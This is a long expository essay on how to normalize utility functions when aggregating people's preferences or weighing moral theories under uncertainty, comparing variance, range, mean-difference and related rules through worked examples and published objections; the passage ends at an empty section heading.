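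Ann's chance of changing the final choice is the sum of her chances over all pairs of options, counting a pair only when one of the two is in the lead. The chance that three options are within reach of each other shrinks with the square of p, so it becomes negligible by comparison. If near-ties are equally common for every pair, a person's influence is proportional to the sum of their gaps, so equal influence requires mean-difference normalization. Ann has a gap of 10 in four pairs and Ben has a gap of 10 in six, so their sums are 40 and 60. To give them equal chances of changing the choice, Ann's scale factor must be 1.5 times Ben's.

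### Counting what a change is worth

A count of tipped decisions leaves out the stakes. According to utilitarianism, changing a decision matters far more when a million lives depend on it than when it is about whether to prick someone with a pin. The authors therefore multiply the chance of tipping each pair of options by the gap between the two. If the gap doubles, the chance of tipping the pair and the value of the change both double, so the pair counts four times as much. Influence is then proportional to the sum of squared gaps, which is proportional to the variance.

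The sums of squared gaps are 400 for Ann and 600 for Ben. Doubling Ann's scale factor doubles both her chance of tipping a pair and the value of doing so, so it quadruples her influence. Equal influence therefore requires the square of Ann's scale factor to be 1.5 times the square of Ben's. Her scale factor must then be about 1.22 times his, which is the ratio that variance normalization gives.

The calculation uses Ann's scaled utilities twice, first to find her chance of tipping the choice and then to value the result. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord explicitly require that the scale used for choosing also be used for measuring influence, a condition they call self-consistency. The result depends on this condition, though they remark that it does not sound like a strong constraint. If we instead value the results on a zero-one scale, a gap of 10 is worth 1 to both Ann and Ben, and equal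 influence requires Ann's scale factor to be 1.5 times Ben's, not 1.22. Any set of positive scale factors gives everyone equal expected gains in some units.

Self-consistency is a sensible condition when no other units are available, but it is harder to defend if people's feelings are already comparable. Suppose Dan has exactly Ann's preferences but feels everything twice as strongly. A small amount of influence benefits him twice as much, so equalizing real gains would require giving his preferences half the weight of hers. That would penalize Dan for caring more. Variance normalization avoids this by giving both the same weight, but it then no longer equalizes their real gains.

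A related argument for variance normalization does not need self-consistency. Demski had earlier described variance normalization as a way to discourage misreporting. In the present setting, Ann's chance of tipping a pair depends on the gap she reports, but her gain depends on the gap she really feels. Her expected gain is proportional to the sum, over all pairs, of the reported gap times the real gap. Variance normalization fixes the sum of the squares of the reported gaps. Under that limit, the sum of products is largest when the reported gaps are proportional to the real ones, so Ann does best by reporting honestly. Changing the unit of her real utilities does not change this. Mean-difference normalization fixes the sum of the gaps themselves, and then Ann can always do at least as well by reporting only two levels of utility. The argument assumes that Ann does not know how others will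 vote, whereas Ben did know when his lie succeeded.

It's also unclear why a tiny amount of influence should be the test. Armstrong also equalizes the value of control in his case for max-mean normalization, but he considers full control over the outcome. A small change in weight is a realistic test for one voter among thousands, but less so for someone who divides their credence between two or three moral theories, since each theory then has a large share of the weight.

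### What the theorem assumes

MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord prove their theorem for a decision-maker who is almost completely ignorant about how credence will be divided among the theories. They make the following assumptions:

- **Symmetry between options.** Relabelling the options does not change the probabilities of the existing totals. Near-ties are therefore equally likely for every pair in a choice.
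- **Full coverage.** The probability density of the totals is positive almost everywhere, so that no region of possible totals is ruled out.
- **Smoothness.** The probabilities have no sudden jumps. If the existing totals were certain to tie exactly, the smallest extra weight would decide everything, and its effect per unit of weight would be infinite.
- **Boundedness.** The average effect over all choices is finite.
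- **Independence between options.** Whether one option appears in a choice reveals nothing about which others appear.

(The proof also needs each pair of options to face the same distribution of numbers of rivals. Independence doesn't guarantee this, though it holds if all options are also equally likely to appear.)

Real choices often violate independence. Suppose a town chooses among summer events in June and among winter events in December. Eve values every summer event at 10 and every winter event at 0. Her utilities have a large variance across all the events, but she is indifferent among the options in each choice, so no scale factor can give her any influence.

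Symmetry fails whenever some options are known to be more popular. If c, d and e have no chance of winning and a and b are nearly tied, only the gap between a and b matters. This gap is 10 for both Ann and Ben, so equal influence would require equal scale factors, but variance normalization still gives Ann the larger one. Equalizing influence here would require weighting each squared gap by how often the two options nearly tie.

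The proof also fails if theories are correlated, because it assumes that the existing total is independent of the theory that receives extra credence. Someone who takes one form of utilitarianism seriously will usually give some credence to other forms, which agree with it about most choices. Suppose the existing total's lead for the option a theory favours is normally distributed, with a mean equal to the theory's own gap between the two options and a standard deviation of 10. Then extra credence is less than half as likely to tip a pair with a gap of 20 as a pair with a gap of 10, because credence in similar theories has usually put the favoured option ahead already. Even after we count what a change is worth, the pair with the larger gap contributes slightly less influence, instead of four times as much.

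The same problem affects blocs of people. If sixty residents share Ann's preferences and forty share Ben's, option a wins by a wide margin under variance normalization, and no individual can tip the result. If the blocs stay the same in later votes, Ben's bloc may keep losing. Members of both blocs still count as equally influential under the theorem, because it averages over all the neighbours they might have had.

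*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023), a study of compromise between distant agents who reason alike, describes the ignorance assumptions as relatively strong. It also gives an example in which variance normalization leaves one party worse off than no compromise would. Two players each have two possible actions. If each does what is best for themselves, both get 0. If player 1 switches to the other action, player 1 gets −1 and player 2 gets 3. The players' utilities have the same variance over the four possible outcomes, so normalization leaves them on the same scale, and the compromise with the highest total has player 1 switch.

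This is a serious problem for a voluntary agreement. It matters less for a town that has to make a decision, or for a person undecided between moral theories, since leaving isn't possible in either case. Any rule that maximizes a total will sometimes make one party lose so that another can gain more.

### Chances or gains

The argument from voting power makes the better case for variance. The choice between Euclidean and taxicab distance is largely a matter of mathematical taste, but there is a substantive reason to count what a change is worth. Someone who rejects counting this can still accept the rest of the argument and arrive at mean-difference normalization. "One person, one vote" gives people equal chances of deciding an election, regardless of how much they care. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord point out that theorists of voting usually have no information about how strong people's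 preferences are, which would explain why they leave strength out. But Lockhart's comparison with democracy treats leaving it out as a merit.

The authors also find it encouraging that two different arguments lead to variance. The arguments are less independent than they look, because the sum of squared distances from the average and the sum of squared gaps between pairs always rise and fall together. Only the voting argument gives a reason for squaring the gaps, and MacAskill's thesis had already used it to single out variance.

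Even a rule that equalizes influence can give bad advice over time. In *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, Gustafsson argues that variance normalization can recommend a series of choices that is worse than the opposite series according to every theory the person finds at all credible. Someone who plans ahead can avoid this by keeping the same scale factors for every choice, because a plan that is worse on every theory also has a lower weighted sum.

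## Concentrated and diffuse stakes

Two people can have equal influence on average but very unequal influence on a single choice. Suppose Fay cares only about keeping the town's riding school, and Gus cares only about late buses. Of the plans the council might consider, one in a hundred keeps the school and half include late buses. Fay and Gus each value the plans they like at 1 and the rest at 0. If the council must choose between a plan that keeps only the school and one that keeps only the late buses, how much Fay's preference counts against Gus's depends on the scaling rule.

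### Caring about one option in a hundred

Let p be the combined weight of the options that a person values at 1, so that p is also their average utility. The gap between an option they like and one they don't is 1 before scaling, so the scaled gap is 1 over the divisor. Range normalization leaves the gap at 1, because best minus worst is 1 whatever the value of p. For the variance, a share p of the options lies 1 − p above the average and a share 1 − p lies p below it, which gives

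p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

and the divisor is the square root of this. For the mean difference, two randomly drawn options differ only if the person likes one and not the other. This has probability 2p(1 − p), and the difference is then 1. For the median deviation, the median is the utility of the larger group of options, so only the smaller group lies away from it. The average distance is therefore p or 1 − p, whichever is smaller.

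| Rule | Scaled gap | Gus (p = 0.5) | Fay (p = 0.01) | Fay's gap ÷ Gus's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Variance | 1/√(p(1 − p)) | 2 | 10.05 | 5.03 |
| Mean difference | 1/(2p(1 − p)) | 2 | 50.5 | 25.3 |
| Median deviation | 1/min(p, 1 − p) | 2 | 100 | 50 |

Under variance normalization, Fay narrowly outweighs five people with Gus's tastes. Under mean difference she outweighs 25 of them, and under median deviation 50 of them match her. The formulas are symmetric in p and 1 − p, so someone who dreads one plan in a hundred has the same scaled gap as Fay.

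Fay's larger gap makes up for all the choices in which she has no stake. Two plans drawn at random differ for Gus half the time but for Fay only about one time in fifty. Mean-difference normalization compensates her exactly, so her average scaled gap over all pairs of plans equals his. Her average is only a twenty-fifth of his under range normalization, a fifth of his under variance normalization, and nearly twice his under median-deviation normalization.

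The scaled gap has no upper limit except under range normalization. If Fay's riding school appeared in one plan in a million, her gap would be about 1,000 under variance normalization and a million under median deviation. The narrower a person's interests, the more neighbours it takes to outvote them on the rare occasions when those interests are at stake.

### Four shapes of moral theory

Moral theories differ in the same way. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* compares the rules on four kinds of theory. A Bipolar theory sorts options into two distant clusters, such as the view that violating rights is wrong and everything else is permissible, with little difference between one violation and another. An Outlier theory rates most options about the same but a few as extremely good and a few as extremely bad, as a utilitarianism with very distant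 upper and lower limits might. A Top-Heavy theory rates most options close to the best and a few as terrible. A Bottom-Heavy theory rates most options close to the worst and a few as extremely good.

The paper makes the comparison with drawings, but a numerical example brings out the same pattern. Let every theory's values run from −1 to 1. The Bipolar theory has half the options at each end. The Outlier theory has 1 per cent at each end and the rest at 0. The Top-Heavy theory has 99 per cent at 1 and 1 per cent at −1, and the Bottom-Heavy theory has the reverse. After scaling, the distance from worst to best is:

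| Rule | Bipolar | Outlier | Top-Heavy | Bottom-Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Variance | 2 | 14.1 | 10.05 | 10.05 |
| Mean difference | 2 | 50.5 | 50.5 | 50.5 |
| Median deviation | 2 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Max-mean | 2 | 2 | 100 | 1.01 |
| Mean-min | 2 | 2 | 1.01 | 100 |

Max-mean and mean-min treat the Top-Heavy and Bottom-Heavy theories very differently, for the same reason that they gave Ann and Cara different divisors. Range normalization treats the two theories alike, but MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord object that it gives Bipolar theories too much power over Outlier theories. In the example, two random options lie at opposite ends of the Bipolar theory's scale half the time, but at opposite ends of the Outlier theory's scale only once in 5,000 draws. If the two theories have equal ranges, the Bipolar theory will dominate nearly every choice.

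Variance, mean difference and median deviation all shrink the Bipolar theory relative to the Outlier theory, as the authors want. They don't think the cases favour any one of the three measures. Median deviation shrinks the Bipolar theory the most, and variance favours the Outlier theory somewhat over the lopsided ones, but the authors have no clear intuition about which of these results is right.

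A theory's shape also depends on how common each kind of option is. A ban on lying is Bipolar if about half of the options are lies, and Top-Heavy if 1 per cent are. Under variance normalization, the wrongness of a lie is 2 in the first case and 10.05 in the second, although the ban is the same.

### Sophie and the murderer at the door

In the main case against range normalization, Sophie has 1 per cent credence in a theory that absolutely forbids lying and 99 per cent in a version of utilitarianism on which no outcome can be better than ten billion happy lives or worse than ten billion lives of agony. A murderer comes to her door, and she can save her family by lying.

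Suppose Sophie's family has four members and utilitarian value is measured in lives saved, with a life of agony as bad as a happy life is good. The range of the utilitarian theory is then 20 billion lives, so range normalization makes a lie as bad as losing that many. (The paper puts it at ten billion lives of agony, which does not affect the argument.) At 1 per cent credence in the ban on lying, the lie weighs 200 million lives, against 0.99 × 4 = 3.96 for saving the family, so Sophie should not lie. Even at 0.000001 per cent credence, the lie would weigh 200 lives. The paper treats this result as incredible and rejects range normalization.

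They argue that variance normalization moves the result in the right direction, but they don't calculate how far. Let L be the limit of ten billion lives, and suppose that a small share e of all options reaches a limit, half at the upper limit and half at the lower, while the rest have a value of about 0. The mean is then 0 and the variance is eL², so the standard deviation is L√e. If e is one in a million, √e is one in a thousand and the standard deviation is ten million lives. Suppose also that half of all options involve lying. A lie is then 2 standard deviations worse than telling the truth, so it weighs as much as twenty million lives. At 1 per cent credence it weighs as much as 200,000 lives, so Sophie should still let the murderer find her family.

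The other rules require the same sacrifice, though the last two come much closer to allowing the lie:

| Rule | Weight of a lie, in lives | Weight at 1% credence | Sophie may lie if e is below about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 20 billion | 200 million | Never, if any option reaches each limit |
| Variance | 20 million | 200,000 | 1 in 2.6 quadrillion |
| Mean difference | 40,000 | 400 | 1 in 100 million |
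| Median deviation | 20,000 | 200 | 1 in 50 million |

These assumptions keep the weight of a lie low. The scaled gap is smallest when p is one half, so each lie would weigh more if lies were rarer. If 1 per cent of options were lies, variance normalization would raise the weight of a lie to about 100 million lives. A lie would also weigh more if there were ordinary differences in value between the remaining options, because these would widen the utilitarian theory's spread.

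Variance normalization permits Sophie to lie only if the standard deviation of utilitarian value is below about 200 lives. Most people never face a choice about billions of lives, so e, the probability of such a choice, may well be tiny. But putting it below one in a quadrillion requires great confidence about which choices could arise.

A defender of variance normalization could reply that utilitarianism gets its share of influence elsewhere. Like Fay, it has most of its stakes in a few rare choices. If a lie would save much more than 200,000 people, Sophie should tell it, whatever the ban implies. This is consistent with equal influence as the voting argument defines it, but it lets a theory Sophie almost certainly rejects determine nearly all her everyday decisions about lying, which was the reason for rejecting range normalization.

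### Stakes without limit

In the example, Sophie's utilitarianism has limits only by assumption. Baker (2024) argues in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism* that someone who is seriously uncertain about morality must give some credence to at least one theory without limits. If welfare adds up, each additional happy person makes the world better by the same amount. Baker cites Bradley Monton's point that if our choices could benefit more orphans, the added orphans' wellbeing would matter just as much as that of the orphans already counted.

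Variance normalization can handle a theory with unbounded stakes only if options with huge stakes are rare enough. Suppose each tenfold increase in stakes makes options rarer by the same factor. The average utility is finite if that factor is more than ten, but the variance is finite only if it is more than a hundred. When the factor is between ten and a hundred, variance can't scale the theory, but the mean difference and median deviation can, because they are finite whenever the average is.

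For example, suppose an infinite list of options has utilities 1.5, 1.5², 1.5³ and so on, with weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The mean is 3, the mean difference is 2.4 and the median deviation is 1.5. But the average squared utility is 1.125 + 1.125² + 1.125³ + …, which grows without limit.

Cutting off the list doesn't give a stable answer. The standard deviation of the first 50 options is about 57, and that of the first 100 is about 1,083. Including the second 50 divides the theory's scale factor by about 19, even though those options have a combined weight of less than one in a quadrillion. As the list grows, the scaled gap between any two given options shrinks towards zero.

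If Sophie's utilitarianism had infinite variance, a lie would outweigh any finite number of lives, however small her credence in the ban on lying. This reverses the original worry about fanaticism, because the theory with enormous stakes loses its influence and a theory with modest stakes and a tiny credence determines the choice.

A different difficulty arises if a theory treats some act as infinitely wrong. In an example from *Moral Uncertainty*, Doug can save ten people by telling a lie, and he has a small credence in an absolutism on which lying is infinitely bad. That theory has no finite variance, and multiplying an infinite loss by a positive scale factor leaves it infinite. The book makes two suggestions, both of which replace variance normalization. The first is to treat absolutism as a mere ranking, which doesn't specify how much worse one option is than another. The second is to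 assume that absolutism and the rival theory agree on how bad a lie is, instead of on the value of a life. On absolutism, saving lives then only breaks ties between options with the same number of lies. *Moral Uncertainty* calls this second comparison less natural, but under it Doug may lie if he gives the rival theory even a ninety-ninth of the credence he gives absolutism.

Baker accepts that normalization avoids fanaticism and the problems of infinite value, but objects to what is lost by normalizing. Baker concedes too much, given what happens to Sophie with and without a limit on value. The objection is still important.

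### Having little at stake

Baker imagines someone with equal credence in two outlooks. One is Peter Singer's view that we must give up a great deal to help distant strangers. The other is Dudeism, a mock religion based on the film *The Big Lebowski*, which recommends taking it easy. It seems this person should spend far more on helping strangers than on bowling, because much more is at stake if Singer is right. Normalization removes this difference in stakes and gives the two outlooks equal influence.

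The same objection applies to people, since every rule so far gives someone with weak preferences as much influence as a neighbour with a lot to lose. A scale that covers many choices doesn't fix this, because it can show that Gus cares more about buses than about schools, but not that he cares less than other people about both.

*Moral Uncertainty* describes an extreme version. Meursault stops believing in the value of art, then of other people's welfare, and finally of his own happiness. Less and less seems to be at stake for him. Suppose that each of these goods is worth 1 and is present in half of all options, independently of the others. Under variance normalization, the weight of his own happiness is 1.15 at the start, 1.41 after he gives up on art, and 2 once his happiness is the only one he still values. The weight drops to zero when he gives up on his happiness too.

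Coming to care about more things has the opposite effect. The book compares a utilitarianism that counts only humans with one that also counts animals, each at half the value of a human. The options are an empty world, a world of 100 humans, and a world of 100 humans and 800 animals. These are worth 0, 100 and 100 on the first theory, and 0, 100 and 500 on the second. Humans seem to have the same value on both theories, but variance normalization makes the 100 humans worth 2.12 on the first and only 0.46 on the second.

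MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord conclude from such cases that variance does not measure how theories really compare. They recommend normalizing by variance only where there is no fact about how the theories compare. This restriction avoids the problem in Baker's example, because they treat it as obvious that our duty to give is much stronger if Singer is right than if he is wrong. Where such a comparison holds, there is no need to normalize. But someone who overrides such comparisons to escape an extreme ban on lying needs a further reason not to override the comparison in Singer's case too.

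When the utilities belong to people, equal scaling can be defended as fair, since it stops a neighbour who feels strongly about everything from winning every dispute with Gus merely because Gus is easy-going or has learned to expect little. Hausman nevertheless thought the zero-one rule unfair, and used its unfairness to argue that wellbeing can't consist in getting what one prefers. According to Weintraub's *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, his argument also depends on his claim that no other rule will do, and on the premise that an account of wellbeing is untenable if it does not allow ethically acceptable comparisons. Weintraub disputes his case for the claim and argues that the premise would also count against other plausible accounts of the good, but neither criticism shows that the zero-one rule is fair.

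The fairness argument for equal scaling is strongest when people are claiming a say in a shared decision. Someone who cares only mildly about the bus timetable is entitled to as much influence over it as anyone else. The argument is much weaker when people are claiming help. A nurse with one dose of painkiller should give it to a patient in agony rather than one with a slight headache, even if both have an equal right to vote.

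## How the result depends on which options are counted

Range normalization required Sophie to tell the murderer the truth because it counted choices about billions of lives that she will almost certainly never face. If she scales her two theories over only the options she does face, lying and telling the truth, each theory has a gap of 1 between those options. Utilitarianism has 99 per cent of her credence, so she should lie.

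Scaling in this way is called narrow normalization, and Lockhart's rule is an example. It sets a new scale for each choice, based only on the options in that choice. Broad normalization sets one scale for all the choices a person might face. Under narrow normalization, Sophie would save her family, but she would also lie to spare a friend a moment's embarrassment, because the gap between her options under utilitarianism would again be 1.

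### Why every narrow rule can cycle

Suppose someone has equal credence in three theories, which value three options as follows:

| Theory | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| S | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| T | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Between A and B alone, R and T favour B, while S favours A. With only two options, all the functions that favour the same option are positive affine transformations of one another, so a normalization must give them the same scaled gap between the options. If the two options have equal weight, all the rules so far also give a gap of that size to the functions that favour the other option. The choice then depends only on the total credence in the functions favouring each option, and B beats A by 2/3 to 1/3. C beats B by the same margin, because R and S favour C. But A beats C, because S and T favour A.

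The proof in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* uses credences of 0.4 in R and 0.3 in each of the other theories, which produce the same cycle. With all three options available, the theories have equal scale factors and C wins with 1.1, against 1.0 for B and 0.9 for A. If B is removed, A beats C by 0.6 to 0.4. Removing a losing option therefore changes the winner, a fault also found in multi-criteria scoring, where it is called rank reversal. Using one fixed scale prevents both the cycle and the reversal, provided the options keep their values from one choice to the next, because each option then has a single total and totals can't form a cycle.

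Cyclic preferences seem to leave people open to exploitation. Someone who holds A might pay a little to swap it for B, then B for C, then C for A, and end up back with A but with less money. *Moral Uncertainty* casts doubt on this argument, citing Arif Ahmed's work on how people with cyclic preferences can avoid such losses. Gustafsson replies that Ahmed's defence fails if people use even minimal backward induction, working out what they would do at the last trade and reasoning back from there.

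MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord give more weight to a different objection, that narrow rules prevent a choice from having higher stakes for one theory than for another. *Moral Uncertainty* answers that when theories are incomparable, there is no fact about which has more at stake. But this reply overlooks comparisons within a theory. Utilitarianism by itself implies that saving four lives matters far more than sparing a friend embarrassment, and a narrow scale discards that information.

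### One scale for all choices

MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord prefer to equalize the expected spread over all the sets of options that a person might face. For variance, let P(D) be the probability of facing the set D, and let Var_D(u) be the variance of u among the options in D. The divisor in every choice is then

√Σ P(D) Var_D(u)

Suppose Ann and Ben's town will hold one of two equally likely votes, each between two options, and they disagree about both. The difference in utility between the options is 10 for Ann and 2 for Ben in the first vote, and 2 for Ann and 10 for Ben in the second. With two equally weighted options, the variance is a quarter of the squared difference, so each of them has an expected variance of (25 + 1)/2 = 13 and they get equal scale factors. Ann wins the first vote and Ben the second. Under a narrow rule, which scales utilities using only the options in the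 current vote, both votes would be ties.

Averaging the variance over choices can give a different result from pooling all the options in one list. Eve liked all the summer events equally and none of the winter ones, so her utilities have a large variance over the pooled list but an expected variance of zero across the separate choices. Sepielli suggested scaling over all conceivable options. MacAskill and his co-authors object that on many moral views an option's value depends on what else is available. For example, saving one person may be admirable if nobody else can be saved, but wrong if saving two would have been just as easy.

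A broad scale is much harder to use, since Sophie would need a rough idea of how each theory's values vary over everything she might ever have to decide. This is one reason why *Moral Uncertainty* tentatively prefers narrow scales, although two of its three authors also wrote the paper that prefers broad ones. That paper's defence is that it offers a criterion of what makes a choice correct, not a procedure for making choices. The defence is more convincing if the scale reflects a fact than if it is a convention for settling choices where there is no fact, since people can't settle a choice with a convention they can't apply. Sampling makes the task a little easier. A reader of Armstrong's *Intertheoretic utility comparison* pointed out that listing every policy is often impractical, and thought that some kind of variance would be the best measure to estimate from a sample. The range is harder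 to estimate because a sample can easily miss the extremes that determine it.

### Whose prior?

To take a sample, one must know how likely each option is. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord take the probabilities from the person's prior beliefs, which they call the fundamental prior. On a subjective view of probability, this prior is a psychological fact about the person, while on an objective view there are facts about what it should be. They leave open which view is right. They avoid using the person's current beliefs because someone could then know in advance that choosing A would change the scale and make them wish they had chosen B.

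Gustafsson finds it implausible that what a conscientious person should do now depends on priors they held in the past. He also agrees with Marcus Pivato's complaint that the weights are an ad hoc addition, which the theory needs in order to work. MacAskill also uses weights on options with the Borda rule, which scores an option by how many others a theory ranks below it and how many above. Tarsney (2019) similarly questions whether any natural choice of these weights would keep irrelevant empirical matters from affecting the result.

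When the utilities belong to several people, their priors may differ. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord reply that this creates no additional problem for variance normalization. If people disagree about probabilities, no group ranking can be both coherent and faithful to their unanimous preferences, so anyone who aggregates preferences already has to adopt a single set of beliefs. However, those beliefs must cover more when the scale is broad. A town ranking a library against a pool only has to agree on what each would lead to, but to scale its residents' utilities broadly, it must also agree on how often libraries, pools and everything else will come up for a vote. Residents could disagree about that even if they expect the same results from the library.

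### Choices that every theory rejects in advance

Gustafsson's objection to variance normalization makes the loss of information about stakes more serious. Suppose someone has equal credence in two theories, T1 and T2, and is about to read a paper with a new argument for one of them, without knowing which. Credence in the theory that the argument supports will rise to 0.6. The person will then face one of two choices:

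| | Value on T1 | Value on T2 |
|---|---|---|
| Paper supports T1: go up | 5 | 1 |
| Paper supports T1: go down | 4 | 4 |
| Paper supports T2: go up | 1 | 5 |
| Paper supports T2: go down | 4 | 4 |

Under a narrow rule, the more credible theory wins any choice between two options, so the person goes up in either case. Before the paper arrives, the chance that T1 is true and the paper will support it is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, so if T1 is true, the chance that the paper will support it is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. On T1, the expected value of always going up is therefore 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4, while always going down is worth 4. By symmetry, the figures are the same on T2. The person can therefore know in advance that the rule leads to a plan that is worse on both theories than always going down. Each expectation uses the values of only one theory, so this result doesn't require a comparison between T1 and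 T2.

The stakes in this case depend on what the paper argues, which may seem contrived. In a longer version, an independent chance event determines them, and the recommended plan is worth 5.3 on each theory while the alternative is worth 6. Gustafsson applies the argument to range and variance normalization, to the Borda rule, and to following one's most credible theory. The argument has a precursor in work on Lockhart's rule. Riedener (2019), in *Constructivism about Intertheoretic Comparisons*, credits Sepielli with showing that Lockhart's rule can require a course of action that is worse on every theory.

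Keeping the same scale factors for every choice again avoids the problem. If the factors are equal, going up is worth 3.4 in the first choice and going down 4, so the person goes down. The same happens in the second choice.

Gustafsson considers several ways of obtaining such a scale. Scaling over all possible options fails for unbounded theories, such as total utilitarianism, whose variance may be undefined. Scaling over all the plans available at the start works in his example, but then the right choice depends partly on options that are no longer available, and it's unclear why the scale should be fixed at the start. Sticking to a plan made at the start means ignoring any moral evidence learned later. Weights from a fundamental prior would also work, but he rejects them for the reasons given above.

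He grants that maximizing expected moral value with constant exchange rates between theories avoids both the dominated plans and the dependence on lost options, even if the rates are arbitrary, and he thinks this may be the best approach available. Equalizing expected variance under a fundamental prior is one way to choose constant rates. If arbitrary rates are acceptable, rates that also give the theories equal influence in some sense can hardly be worse. This defense of variance normalization doesn't help narrow rules, so his argument counts heavily against the narrow version that *Moral Uncertainty* prefers.

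### Duplicated options

A fixed scale still depends on how one counts the options. Suppose Hugo and Ines are choosing an outing. Hugo values the lake at 1, the fort at 0 and the shopping centre at −1, while Ines values the fort at 1, the lake at 0 and the shopping centre at −1. The lake and the fort tie. Then they discover a second bus to the fort, just as good as the first, and add it to the list as a fourth option:

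| | Hugo | Ines |
|---|---|---|
| Lake | 1 | 0 |
| Fort, first bus | 0 | 1 |
| Fort, second bus | 0 | 1 |
| Shopping centre | −1 | −1 |

The numbers come from *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, in which Armstrong uses them to test how clones, options that each person values equally, affect each rule's result. With the second bus added, Hugo's variance is 0.5 and Ines's is about 0.69, so the lake scores 1.41, each trip to the fort scores 1.21, and they no longer tie. The lake also wins under mean-difference, median-deviation and mean-min normalization, but the fort wins under max-mean. Only range normalization keeps the tie, because a copy of an existing option can't change the best or worst value.

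*Moral Uncertainty* addresses this by weighting the options. If the fort had a weight of 1/3, each bus gets 1/6, and both variances return to their original value of 2/3. This works when someone merely describes one option more finely, but Gustafsson points out that it doesn't work when a duplicate is actually added. If the bus company puts on a second bus, the two trips together have a higher prior probability than the first trip alone, so the fort's share of the weight rises and a narrow scale changes as before. Under a broad scale, today's extra bus makes no difference, because the prior already fixes the scale factors. So the weights solve the problem of clones only for the broad version, and even then the prior has to specify how common duplicates are.

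### Distinctions that nobody cares about

Armstrong's other tests concern possible worlds that differ only in ways that matter to nobody, such as the colour of the ink in a proposal. In his tests the options are whole policies, which specify what to do in each world, and all policies have equal weight. The results are:

| Rule | Reversing a function | Clones | Weak irrelevance | Strong irrelevance |
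|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Max-mean | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Mean-min | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Mean difference | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Variance | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |

Armstrong's companion post, *Intertheoretic utility comparison: simple theory*, separates weak and strong irrelevance. Weak irrelevance applies when there are only two possible observations and they differ in nothing that matters. It requires that ruling one out change nothing. Strong irrelevance requires the same when a third observation is also possible. Elsewhere he uses a single test, called combining indistinguishable choices, which variance normalization fails. That test includes a third world, so it corresponds to strong irrelevance. Variance normalization passes the weak test because splitting the only world in two shrinks everyone's standard deviation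 in the same proportion.

Suppose there are two worlds, each with probability 1/2. One theory cares only about what happens in the first world, and another cares only about the second. In each world the person chooses between two acts. The theory that cares about that world values one act at 1 and the other at −1. Each theory's utility for a policy is half the value of the relevant act, so both utilities have a variance of 1/4 and the theories get equal scale factors. Adding a third world can make these factors unequal.

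Now divide the second world into k worlds that differ only in the colour of some ink. The person will see the colour before acting, and so can choose separately in each. The second theory's utility is the sum of k independent terms, each equal to 1/(2k) or −1/(2k), and its variance is

k × 1/(4k²) = 1/(4k)

Its standard deviation falls from 1/2 to 1/(2√k), so its scale factor rises by a factor of √k, or ten with a hundred colours. If the two theories disagree about another choice that barely affects the variances, the second can win even if its utility gap is only slightly more than a tenth of the first's. Under range normalization the ink makes no difference, because the best policy still includes the better act in every case and the worst policy still includes the worse act.

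Armstrong calls this failure a big worry because it means we can't set aside the irrelevant features of the world and scale over the rest. But the failure results from treating whole policies as the options. The expected variance that MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord recommend passes the test because it is an average over separate choices. Each of the k worlds has probability 1/(2k), and the second theory's variance within it is 1, so the expected variance is k × 1/(2k) = 1/2 for every k.

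Range normalization passes every test partly because of which tests Armstrong chose. A commenter on the companion post objected that one shouldn't be able to rig the result by adding impossible outcomes that one theory considers extremely good or bad and another considers neutral. A single such outcome can multiply the first theory's range and shrink its scale factor accordingly, however little weight it has, whereas its effect on the variance is negligible if its weight is small enough. The commenter also saw a problem with discarding impossible outcomes, because people who agree on a compromise before they know what is possible need a scale that doesn't change when they find out.

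### Replacing the random policy with a random dictator

Max-mean normalization, the rule Armstrong found most appealing, passes both irrelevance tests but fails the test for clones, because adding a copy of an option changes what a random policy is likely to do. In *Best utility normalisation method to date?* (2019), he admits that the random policy is hard to define. It might choose outputs at random or outcomes at random, and if one option leads to twenty later choices and another to none, it's unclear how often each should occur. It also includes options that aren't sensible under any theory.

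He therefore replaces it with a random dictator, much as his reader had suggested. The random dictator draws a utility function at random, weighted by credence, and follows that function's best policy. Each utility function is divided by its utility under its own best policy minus its expected utility under the random dictator. Clones don't affect this divisor, and neither do policies that no function ranks best.

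The random dictator only sets the scale, so a compromise can still win. Suppose n equally credible theories each assign 1 to their own favourite, 1/2 to a shared second choice and 0 to everything else. The random dictator's expected value is 1/n under each theory, so they all have the same divisor. The shared option has a total proportional to n/2, against 1 for each favourite. It therefore wins if n is more than two, although a random dictator would never choose it.

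However, the rule favours theories with high credence. Suppose two theories have credences of 0.9 and 0.1, and each assigns 1 to its own favourite and 0 to the other's. The random dictator has an expected value of 0.9 on the first theory's scale, which gives that theory a divisor of 0.1. The second theory's divisor is 0.9. Dividing each credence by its divisor gives weights of 9 and 1/9, a ratio of 81 to 1 instead of 9 to 1. If the theories were weighted by credence alone, a compromise worth 0.95 to the first theory and 0.9 to the second would beat the first theory's favourite by 0.945 to 0.9. Under the random-dictator scale, it loses by 8.65 to 9. The same happens if nine out of ten equally credible theories agree.

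Armstrong notes that the obvious fixes create discontinuities. For instance, leaving the credences out of the final sum would restore the ratio of 9 to 1. But as a theory's credence fell towards zero, its weight would approach 1, then drop to 0 when the credence reached zero. He wasn't sure how much the double counting matters, but it is hard to reconcile with the principle of equal say, which makes influence proportional to credence.

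### Learning the size of the universe

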